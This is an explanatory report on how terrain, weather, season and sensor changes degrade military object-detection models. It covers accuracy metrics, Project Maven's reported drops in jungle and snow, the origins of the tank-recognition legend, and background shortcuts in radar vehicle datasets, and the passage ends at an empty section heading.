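# Terrain, region, season, weather and lighting shifts in military computer vision

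## What a change of environment does to a vision model, and how the loss is measured

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Armed forces use it to find and classify vehicles, ships, people and mines in pictures from satellites, drones, vehicles and weapons, a task the military has long called automatic target recognition (ATR). Most current systems learn from example images and work best on images that resemble them. Snow, haze, darkness, a forest in leaf or an unfamiliar city can each lower their accuracy. Engineers call such a difference between the training images and the images a model later processes a domain shift. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), from the Dutch and Swedish defense research institutes, argue in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that military work is especially exposed to domain shift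 because representative military images are expensive or impossible to collect, and a small training set leaves more conditions uncovered.

Most of the images come from two kinds of camera. A visible-light camera records the light that surfaces reflect, so it depends on the sun or a lamp. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces emit, in the mid-wave band (3–5 micrometers) or the long-wave band (8–14 micrometers), and it works in the dark. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) point out in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* that by day a mid-wave image contains a good deal of reflected sunlight, while emitted heat dominates a long-wave image. In either band, a vehicle stands out only if it looks warmer or colder than the ground behind it, and that contrast changes as the scene heats and cools over the day.

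### From image to detection

The software that finds objects in images is usually a detector. To train one, people draw a box around every object it should find in thousands of images and label each box with a class, such as tank, truck or fishing boat. A training program then runs the detector on these images, measures how much its boxes and classes differ from the human ones, and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the error. The detectors that Lenhard and colleagues trained to find small drones have between 3 million and 44 million of these numbers, and training went through the images 300 times. A detector can learn any pattern that separates trucks from their surroundings in the training images, because nothing in this procedure favors patterns that will still work elsewhere.

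For each image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box counts as a detection only if its score is high enough. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, describes a common way to set this threshold, which is to try several values on a separate set of validation images and fix the best one before the test. A threshold chosen on desert images is then used unchanged in snow, where a box with the same score may be more or less likely to be correct.

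To grade the result, an evaluator compares the surviving boxes with the human ones. A box is correct if it overlaps a true box by enough, where overlap means the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give 50% as the typical limit. The comparison yields a number of correct detections, a number of false ones and a number of missed objects, and the usual measures are ratios of these:

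- Probability of detection = correct ÷ (correct + missed). It is the share of real objects that the detector found. Computer scientists call it recall.
- Precision = correct ÷ (correct + false), the share of detections that are right.
- False alarm rate = false detections per image, per square kilometer or per hour.

Take ten images with five vehicles in them. A detector returns six boxes, ranked here by confidence.

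| Confidence | Correct? | Recall down to this box | Precision down to this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 0.90 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 0.80 | no | 40% | 67% |
| 0.60 | yes | 60% | 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | yes | 80% | 67% |

With a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain. Probability of detection is 60%, precision is 75%, and the false alarm rate is 0.1 per image. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the probability of detection to 80% and doubles the false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes the table in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve. Each vehicle accounts for a fifth of recall, so the area is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.68, or 68 out of 100. The zero is for the vehicle the detector never found. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

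Average precision needs no confidence threshold, which makes it convenient for research but somewhat misleading in the field. If snow halved every confidence score in the table, the ranking would stay the same and average precision would still be 68, but no box would reach 0.5 and the system would report nothing. Lenhard and colleagues found something similar when they trained a detector on one collection of thermal drone footage and tested it on footage from a different camera. It scored 54 in average precision (at a lenient 25% overlap) but missed 93% of the drones at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25.

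### Three ways to fail

A change of environment can alter how a scene looks while leaving the target plainly visible. If a dark vehicle moves from pale sand to white ground with a different texture, a person can still spot it easily, but a detector that relied on the sand will have trouble. The camera's own processing can also change the image. Many thermal cameras adjust contrast automatically from frame to frame, and Lenhard and colleagues show a sequence in which the detector lost a drone after an abrupt contrast change, although the drone stayed visible. More training data is the right remedy in these cases because the image still shows the target, and examples from the new conditions can train the detector to find it.

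Darkness, smoke and leaves remove the information itself. *ACDC* (2021), a collection of driving scenes in fog, night, rain and snow, marks "invalid regions" in its images, meaning areas whose content nobody can make out. To label them, the annotators needed the original video and a picture of the same place in normal conditions. A model that receives only the bad image can at best guess from the surroundings. Thermal images lose information in a similar way when target and background look equally warm, which is called thermal crossover. In the drone tests of Lenhard and colleagues, the share of missed drones was 38% without crossover and 65% with it. A shortage of training examples probably does not explain the difference, since over half of the drones in that dataset carry the crossover label, but the comparison does not fully separate crossover from other difficulties in the same frames.

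However, concealment is often partial, and then training still helps. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested a military vehicle detector on vehicles under branches, netting and special camouflage covers. Pasting black bars over some of the training images raised the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6 mAP. The bars look nothing like camouflage, so they presumably helped by training the detector to use whatever parts of a vehicle remain visible.

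The background can also produce false detections when it contains objects that resemble targets, such as truck-sized rocks, wave crests or warm roofs. Probability of detection does not measure this failure, because a detector may find every real target and still report false ones. In the drone tests, false detections made up 11% of all detections in front of buildings and about 1% in front of jungle or water. Some were aircraft, and others were letters and digits that the camera had overlaid on the image. Training on images of such lookalikes, labeled as background, can teach a detector to reject them if they differ visibly from real targets. A rock and a truck that each fill the same few pixels may not. A large number of training images is not enough either, since building scenes made up 43% of the training frames and still had the lowest average precision of any background.

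The signal-to-clutter ratio is a standard infrared measure of how strongly a target stands out from its surroundings. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the mean brightness of the target minus that of the nearby background, divided by the standard deviation of the background. Thermal crossover pushes the numerator toward zero, and rough ground or broken cloud raises the denominator. Either change makes the target harder to pick out, even before any software processes the image.

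For a trained model, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to find out which kind of new data would help. Let P stand for the training conditions, Q for the deployment conditions, and S for inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on an input x under P and under Q. The rise in error from P to Q is then exactly the sum of three terms:

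- Mean of R_P over S, minus mean of R_P over P. This is large if deployment brings more of the cases that were already hard in training, such as distant vehicles. Giving those cases more weight in training may be enough.
- Mean of R_Q − R_P over S. This is large if the same input now goes with a different answer: a gray blur that was always empty road may, in fog, hide a truck. The remedy is newly labeled data or a different input, for instance another sensor.
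- Mean of R_Q over Q, minus mean of R_Q over S. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that it rarely or never met in training. New labeled examples of exactly those inputs are what it lacks.

The method needs some labeled images from the deployment environment, but it can work with too few to train a new model.

### Reading a drop with three scores

Published results usually give only a model's score in its training environment and a lower score somewhere else. These two scores don't show how much of the loss could be recovered with different training data. Suppose a model trained on desert images scores 70 in desert and 35 in snow, a drop of 35 points. Training the same model on snow images and testing it in snow would show how much of that drop is recoverable. If it scores 60, training on snow images can recover 25 of the 35 points. The other 10 reflect harder conditions or a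 harder test set.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring domain shifts, uses wheat counting to show why this comparison is needed. A model trained to count wheat heads in images of European fields may do worse in North American fields. But wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count. Only by testing two models on the same fields, one trained on images from that region and one not, can we measure how much accuracy is lost because the fields are unfamiliar.

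Two recent studies report enough to make the calculation. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on thermal images from three drone datasets and tested it on two others, VTUAV and Kust4K. Lenhard and colleagues used footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, and trained a detector on each camera's footage.

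| Case | Trained and tested at home | Same model, deployment environment | Model with deployment data | Drop | Recoverable | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert to snow (hypothetical) | 70 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Three datasets to VTUAV (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 | 25.6 | 52.3 | 37.7 | 26.7 | 11.0 |
| Three datasets to Kust4K (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 | 50.8 | 67.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 | −4.2 |
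| InfraTec to FLIR (Lenhard and colleagues) | 69.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

The VTUAV result is much like the hypothetical snow example, but on Kust4K the recoverable part is larger than the drop. The Kust4K test images are easier than the ones at home, which hid part of the loss, so the 12.5-point drop alone understates the value of new data. With the two cameras, the drop overstates that value because almost all of the 7.6 points remain lost after retraining. Buying FLIR images for that model would have been close to a waste.

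The remainder can include the effect of bad labels as well as physical limits such as fog. Another drone dataset in the same tests, LRDDv3, has loosely drawn boxes, some of which barely touch the drone, and even a detector trained on it reached only 41.8 at the lenient overlap. The recoverable part may be underestimated, because a model trained on only a few hundred snow images may score lower than is possible in snow. The three scores also don't identify the cause of a loss. Drones filmed VTUAV from 5 to 20 meters up and most of the training images from 40 meters or higher, so altitude may account for much of the loss attributed to environment. To isolate one cause, Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend synthetic test images in which only the weather or only the light changes, but they caution that the conclusions are no better than the simulation.

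### Why the third score is usually missing

The third score requires a second training set with many labeled images from the deployment environment, and a shortage of those images is normally the reason for studying the shift. *WILDS* could not include a comparison model trained purely on deployment data for any of its datasets. Where possible, it used a model trained on a mixture of data from the original and deployment environments instead, as Eker and colleagues also did.

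Military data is even scarcer. In the camouflage study by Stein and colleagues, the detector scored 86.6 mAP on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, a drop of 29.8 points. The team had 303 images of real camouflage for testing and trained no detector on real camouflage, so how much of the drop such training would recover is unknown. At least 13 points were recoverable, because the score rose to 69.9 when the team added training images in which an image generator had painted camouflage onto ordinary vehicles. The published accuracies for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in drone and satellite images, also lack a score for a model trained on the new conditions.

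A study that reports all three scores can still mislead if its models differ in design or training settings. Researchers who adapt detectors to new conditions call the unadapted model "source-only" and the one trained with deployment labels the "oracle". Several papers reported adapted models that beat the oracle, which is odd because the adapted models had no access to those labels. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, traced this result to comparison models with weaker designs and training settings. When every model had the same design and settings, no existing adapted model beat the oracle, and many did not beat the source-only model.

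### Why losses from different studies do not line up

A fall from 70 to 35 and a fall from 20 to 10 both halve the score, but the first is a loss of 35 points and the second a loss of 10. Small differences near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to. For example, if the probability of detection falls from 95% to 90%, the number of missed targets doubles. With a small test set, a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

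The choice of metric can reverse a result. On one of the thermal test sets of Lenhard and colleagues, a detector trained on LRDDv3 beat the detector trained for that environment, 74.6 to 68.5, when a box needed only 25% overlap to count. Averaged over stricter limits from 50% to 95%, it lost by 35.8 to 49.5. Part of the reason is that boxes are drawn differently in the two datasets, which lowers the score more under the stricter limits. Comparisons of false alarm rates similarly depend on the unit. Bouwmans and colleagues explain that some studies count false detections per image, while others add up their area in pixels, so that one large false blob can outweigh several small ones.

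Precision also depends on how common targets are in the images. The detector in the example above produced one false alarm in ten images and had a precision of 75%. If the same five vehicles were spread over a thousand images, as they might be in a search of open country, the detector would still find three of them. At the same false alarm rate, it would also produce about a hundred false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 3%.

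## Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven is the best-documented case of vision models losing accuracy when a military used them somewhere new. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the program includes both these detection models and Maven Smart System, a map-based platform on which officers view the detections alongside other intelligence and choose targets. The published accuracy figures are for the detection models, and most come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

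### Somalia and Afghanistan

Manson told The Wire China that the team started in places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American drones were already filming there. The service members who volunteered to label the video were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images, so the team turned to commercial firms. According to The Economist's review of her book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

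The models needed adjusting even where conditions differed only slightly from their training video. In December 2017, analysts at an undisclosed site in the Middle East tried them on video from a small ScanEagle drone, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after a handful of updates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said at the time that a real location always differs a little from the training video, with differences such as thicker scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.

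Manson's account of the early models is less favorable. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they processed each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. More than half of the detections there were wrong, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book. In Afghanistan the next year, the models mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. These reports may describe different trials, but they would be compatible even if they described the same one. A model that finds 80 of 100 real objects and also draws 90 false boxes has a recall of 80% and a precision of 47%.

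### The Philippines and Ukraine

Models that had become good enough for desert conditions failed in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that the objects there were different, the background was mostly green, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy* relates from her book that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where the background behind a person was dense green jungle instead of dry, yellowish ground.

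Maven faced a harder test in Ukraine. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, sent people to Europe to help find Russian equipment and pass its location to the Ukrainians. According to Manson, the models could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so officers could not use them to check whether a strike had worked. That failure has little to do with terrain or weather, since the models would have needed training images of tanks labeled as wrecks.

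The sensor had probably changed as well. Maven began with drone video and, Kraus notes, started training models on satellite photographs only in 2020. In Ukraine the team relied heavily on satellites. Some of the poor scores may therefore be due to newer models working from a different height and angle, as well as to the snow.

The team responded by obtaining more satellite images, including many of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sending them to the companies that supplied the models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson names Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among the suppliers. The team also cut more than 1,500 models down to two dozen for use in Ukraine. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. Images of a column of tanks on a road are a narrow sample, and a model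 trained on them may still have been poor at detecting a single tank under trees.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, analysts searching a ten-by-ten-kilometer area would have to reject a thousand false detections.

### How long the recovery took

No source gives a date by which the models had recovered. Manson says in one interview that the team pressed its suppliers to retrain models overnight, and in another that the improvement "took time". Both accounts are plausible, because even if a training run took only one night, the team first had to get the images, and someone had to label them and test the retrained models.

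Kraus writes that by May 2022, after some early technical difficulties, the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians. On some days it shared 70 with Maven's help, and on the record day 267. That suggests about three months from invasion to routine use, which is the nearest thing to an upper limit on the recovery time. But the number of locations shared doesn't measure detection accuracy, since people reviewed the detections and the corps drew on other intelligence. The snow had also melted by May, which may explain part of the recovery.

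In the first ten months of support to Ukraine, Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024). That figure covers the whole platform, so a new map display would presumably count as much as a retrained model. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes a regular 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release for the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises. Even this may be slow for an opening battle, but it is well within the six months after which Shanahan predicted algorithms would be obsolete or less useful (OTH, *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1*, 2018).

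Security rules can add to the delay. Developers often lack permission to see the classified images they need for retraining, and approval procedures freeze a model at the version that passed. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over most of Maven's image work, describes these obstacles in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, accepted early failures as necessary. He argued that the only way to improve AI was to use it in real wars before it was reliable, Manson recounts in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. By that reasoning, the first weeks in Ukraine were part of improving the system, but the Ukrainians needed its detections during those weeks.

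### Sixty percent against eighty-four

The best-known accuracy figures come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with closer to 60% for Maven. Experts told her that Maven's accuracy could fall as low as 30% when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was used to detect a new type of object.

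News reports later shortened this. The Kyiv Independent, for instance, gave the 30% figure for snowy conditions only. The longer version combines three different problems. Snow may leave a tank in plain view, while thick cloud hides it from a visible-light satellite camera. A model can also fail on a new type of vehicle, even when the ground and weather have not changed.

There is also no soldiers' score for the difficult images, since the 24-point gap between soldiers and software is for tank identification in general. Without that score, it is unclear how much the model could improve on those images. If soldiers still recognized 80% of tanks in snow, the tanks must have been visible and the model should be able to improve a great deal. If soldiers also fell to 35%, the model would have little room to improve.

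### How far to trust the figures

None of the published accounts defines "accuracy". A fall from 70% to 30% could mean that the models missed more people, that more of their boxes were wrong, or that they found the objects but mislabeled them. Part of the fall could also come from the confidence threshold, which an engineer can change in minutes. Manson reports that the team struggled to test its models, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. People hidden by jungle are presumably harder for anyone to spot than people on open ground, so some of the 40-point drop would probably have remained even after training on Philippine images.

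The drop cannot be attributed to the jungle alone, because the objects also changed, and perhaps the height and quality of the video did too. Controlled experiments can change the region or the snow cover while holding more of the other conditions constant than a deployment can.

The 2024 podcast, the 2026 interviews and both reviews all rely on one reporter's conversations with people who built or used Maven, so their repetition of these figures is not independent confirmation. Kraus warns that she may sometimes have received a curated view. That worry applies more to the successes than to the failures, because people proud of a project have little reason to invent embarrassing numbers for it. But team members often clashed with each other and with the rest of the Pentagon, and a rival might well have remembered the worst result.

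Manson's account has some support from interviews that Probasco and her team conducted with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. Soldiers said they noticed that an algorithm still worked but performed worse as the weather shifted. They consulted the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy decline. Probasco gives no scores, and her interviewees came from some of the same organizations as Manson's, so the two investigations are not fully independent. Her interviews do confirm that weather affected the models and that users noticed.

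The case is good evidence that models trained on real combat footage, in a well-funded program with large suppliers, could become nearly useless in a new theater. It is also fairly good evidence that missing data caused part of the drop in scores in Ukraine, since scores began to rise once the suppliers had local images. But the 40 points lost in the Philippines should not be taken as an estimate of how much jungle degrades a detector, and the Ukrainian figures are too vague to show how much of the drop came from snow, unfamiliar tanks or a change of sensor.

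### Chinese ships and the record since 2025

Maven is now used far more widely, but public accuracy figures that carry a date seem to stop in 2024. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. That figure measures speed, and because much of Iran is arid, the campaign provides little evidence of how the models perform in forest or snow. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

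Pierson is more optimistic. She considers computer vision mature and argues that foundation models, large models trained on broad data before any specific task, now adapt to new environments with fewer labeled images. She gives no test results for Maven, and she accepts that telling one tank model from another, as targeting requires, still depends on labels that analysts continually update for new variants, camouflage and surroundings. Detecting a vehicle in snow may now be much easier than identifying it.

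In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting a large set of images of Chinese vessels and training models on them, to have the data before a war. In the summer of 2025 officials showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a demonstration in which a model recognized a Chinese destroyer. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman that the models could do this "sometimes", and she told The Wire China that accuracy was not where anyone would want it, despite the enormous amount of data.

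Part of the difficulty was a change of viewpoint. The team had adapted models first built to find things like tanks in satellite images, and now wanted to run them on drones in the air and on the water. A destroyer's outline seen from a small boat has little in common with its outline seen from orbit. Other difficulties were that the algorithms arrived late and that the drone manufacturers preferred their own vision software, although Manson understands that they had trained it on much less data. Some planners would accept more mistakes at sea than in a city, reasoning that a weapon that misses at sea usually hits water.

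Some of the drone boats carry only one camera, and Manson reports that a little seawater on the lens could be enough to make the software lose track of a ship. More training images of Chinese destroyers would not help while water blocks the view of the target, but a second camera might, because spray is less likely to block both lenses at once.

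## Models that learn the background: the tank story and documented cases

Maven's models may have failed in the Philippines partly because they had learned to associate people with the dry, yellowish ground behind them. Engineers use the term "background shortcut" for a feature of the scene, rather than the object, that a model relies on because it predicted the right label in training. The best-known example is a story about tanks.

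In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

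### Where the tank story came from

The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected about twenty versions and found that they differ on almost every detail. In some the tanks are in sunshine, and in others they are under cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed two rolls of film developed differently. In other versions, the network learned the angle of the shadows, or the trees. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. No version cites a primary source. The citations tend to lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a "legend" when they published it in 1992. Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

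The tank story likely began with a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network trained to detect tanks in pictures. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not report in the email that anyone had checked this.

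Branwen thinks the talk described work at Philco-Ford by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a paper on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. This is an inference, because Fredkin didn't name the speaker. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That would have left the rumor without a published reply.

Fredkin's objection also seems not to apply to their method. It began with a Laplacian, which in its simplest form subtracts each pixel's brightness from the average of the pixels around it, so adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel doesn't change the result. A 1962 report from the same group noted that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A network that receives only the result cannot sort pictures by average brightness. It could still detect the sharp edges of shadows on a sunny day,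 but Branwen notes that the photographs appear to share similar lighting.

### How a shortcut forms, and why the usual test hides it

Suppose an army photographs its tanks on a gravel range and its trucks at a grassy depot. A network trained to tell them apart can reduce its training errors just as well by learning the texture of gravel as by learning the shape of a gun barrel. Gravel may even be easier to learn, because it fills more of the image and looks much the same from every side. Once the network has used the ground to eliminate most of its training errors, learning the barrel's shape would reduce them only slightly more.

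Suppose a model is trained to tell tanks from trucks, and the vehicle's outline indicates the right class in 80% of the training images and the ground in 95%, with independent errors. The most accurate rule for these images weights each clue by its log-odds, which are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the outline and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the ground. A correctly trained model therefore follows the ground whenever the clues disagree, and it scores 95%. At a new site where tanks and trucks are equally common on every surface, the same model scores 50%, although the outline alone would still give 80%.

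Engineers usually test a model on a random sample of images held back from training. Every tank in that sample also stands on gravel, so the model scores 95% on the test too. Video makes the problem worse. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes DSIAC, a widely used American infrared collection whose videos each contain 1,800 frames with stationary, similar backgrounds. Successive frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

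### Vehicles recognized from the grass around them

The best-documented shortcuts come from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the radar beam did not reach. The standard public dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. It contains images of ten military vehicles on flat grassland. In the standard test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15°. They now identify about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

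Researchers have known for two decades that part of this score comes from the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach found in 2004 that several methods scored high by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified over 40% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image. The network scored 73.3% using only the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame of ground.

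That result shows how much information the ground contains, but not how much a network uses when the vehicle is also visible. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on complete images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with the surrounding clutter hidden. The network recognized the ZSU air-defense vehicle 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. But it recognized the BTR70, an armored personnel carrier, 6% of the time from the vehicle alone and 70% of the time from the clutter alone.

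The network identified the ZIL truck 97% of the time with the truck blacked out, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain. The 33% figure does not show that vehicles are hard to recognize without their surroundings, because a network that Shaya trained and tested on only the central 64 by 64 pixels scored 98.5%. Part of the loss may come from the black surround itself, which does not appear in the complete images used for training.

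Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each region contributes to a decision. They divided every image into clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S) and filled hidden regions with noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible. The contribution of the clutter is then

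⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

The clutter's contribution is its Shapley value, the average gain from revealing it across every order in which the three regions could appear. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total across eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, but also the largest clutter share, and the vehicle accounted for only 27% of the network's decision.

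This is partly because the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differs between classes, in nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. Li and colleagues removed this clue by randomly rescaling the brightness of the ground. The clutter shares fell, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture. It is uncertain why the ground differs by vehicle, because the relevant details of how MSTAR was collected are not public.

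### The same shortcut in a newer dataset

ATRNet-STAR is a much larger radar collection, designed to be harder than MSTAR. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya ran the same tests on it. One version of the benchmark splits all images at random into training and test sets. Another uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and a factory, a city and woodland for testing.

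| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle region only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

More scenes did not remove the shortcut, presumably because the ground around each vehicle was still distinctive. In new scenes the background went from useful to harmful, as in the calculation above, and removing it raised accuracy by 8 points.

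But most of the loss remained when only the vehicle region was visible. Accuracy was 94.7% on held-out images from the training scenes and 30.8% on images from new scenes. The background may account for more than those 8 points, because about two thirds of the "vehicle region" typically lay outside the vehicle's box. The region was an 80-pixel square, and the typical box measured 45 by 45 pixels. The training set was also small, and nearby structures can change a vehicle's own radar echoes, so the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed to the remaining loss.

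### Infrared and visible-light images

There is less evidence from infrared imagery, and most of it is synthetic. Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, used computer-generated thermal images of a tank, a truck and an armored personnel carrier. A map of the image areas that influenced the network often highlighted the background. The researchers then trained one network on vehicles with the background removed, and a second, on complete images, to reproduce the first one's internal responses. Across four network designs, ordinary training gave 67 to 75% accuracy, and the better of two versions of the new method gave 89 to 93%.

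Replacing the test backgrounds with plain colors lowered the ordinarily trained networks' scores by 0 to 10 points. This loss is modest, and scores from ordinary training varied by several points from run to run. The larger difference between the two training methods suggests that the ordinary networks had learned too little about the vehicles, whatever they were using instead.

For visible light, the clearest numbers come from civilian photographs. Arif and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Sehwag and colleagues in which accuracy on a standard photo collection fell from 75% to 46% when only the backgrounds changed. Branwen also quotes an account that resembles the tank story but has a named witness, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. His students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned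 to identify the species by the bubbles.

### Would a modern network still make the mistake?

Branwen gives several reasons why a current network would be unlikely to learn average brightness instead of tanks. Engineers routinely adjust every image to a standard brightness and contrast, which removes the clue in the story. They also train on randomly shifted, flipped, brightened or darkened copies. But both precautions leave the texture of the ground intact. Shaya standardized the contrast of each image and used flips and shifts, and the network still reached 73.3% without the vehicle. In tests by Belloni and colleagues, though, a network trained without random shifts seemed to rely more on the background for some vehicles.

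Modern image networks also respond more readily to edges and small patterns than to averages over the whole image. This makes them less likely to rely on the brightness of the sky, but they can still rely on grass, because it is a small repeating pattern.

Pretraining is a stronger argument, because a network that has already learned general knowledge of shapes from millions of varied photographs should depend less on chance patterns in one small dataset. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on photographs raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's test accuracy from 55% to 98% and reduced its reliance on clutter, yet its clutter share was still the highest of the eight. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about 6 points more than the network pretrained on photographs. It scored 16.8% on whole images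 in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, so radar pretraining did not solve the problem there either.

Branwen expects engineers to notice the remaining cases, because they can map which parts of an image influence the result and will often require the network to locate the tank too. Dietterich's group found the bubbles with such a map. A detector that must draw a box around a tank cannot succeed by measuring the brightness of the sky, though it could still use the ground next to the tank to decide what kind of tank it is. MSTAR images are already cropped around the vehicle, so networks trained on them do not have to locate it.

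Branwen is probably right that a model is now unlikely to fail as the one in the story did, by sorting on brightness alone. Branwen's claim that biased datasets are not "a particularly serious or common problem" fits military target recognition less well. The evidence offered for it is that classifiers lost accuracy on a new photo collection without becoming useless, such as a car classifier that fell from 57% to 36%. The network tested on new scenes in ATRNet-STAR also stayed well above guessing, but a system that names the wrong vehicle three times out of four is of little use for choosing targets.

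### Checks for shortcuts

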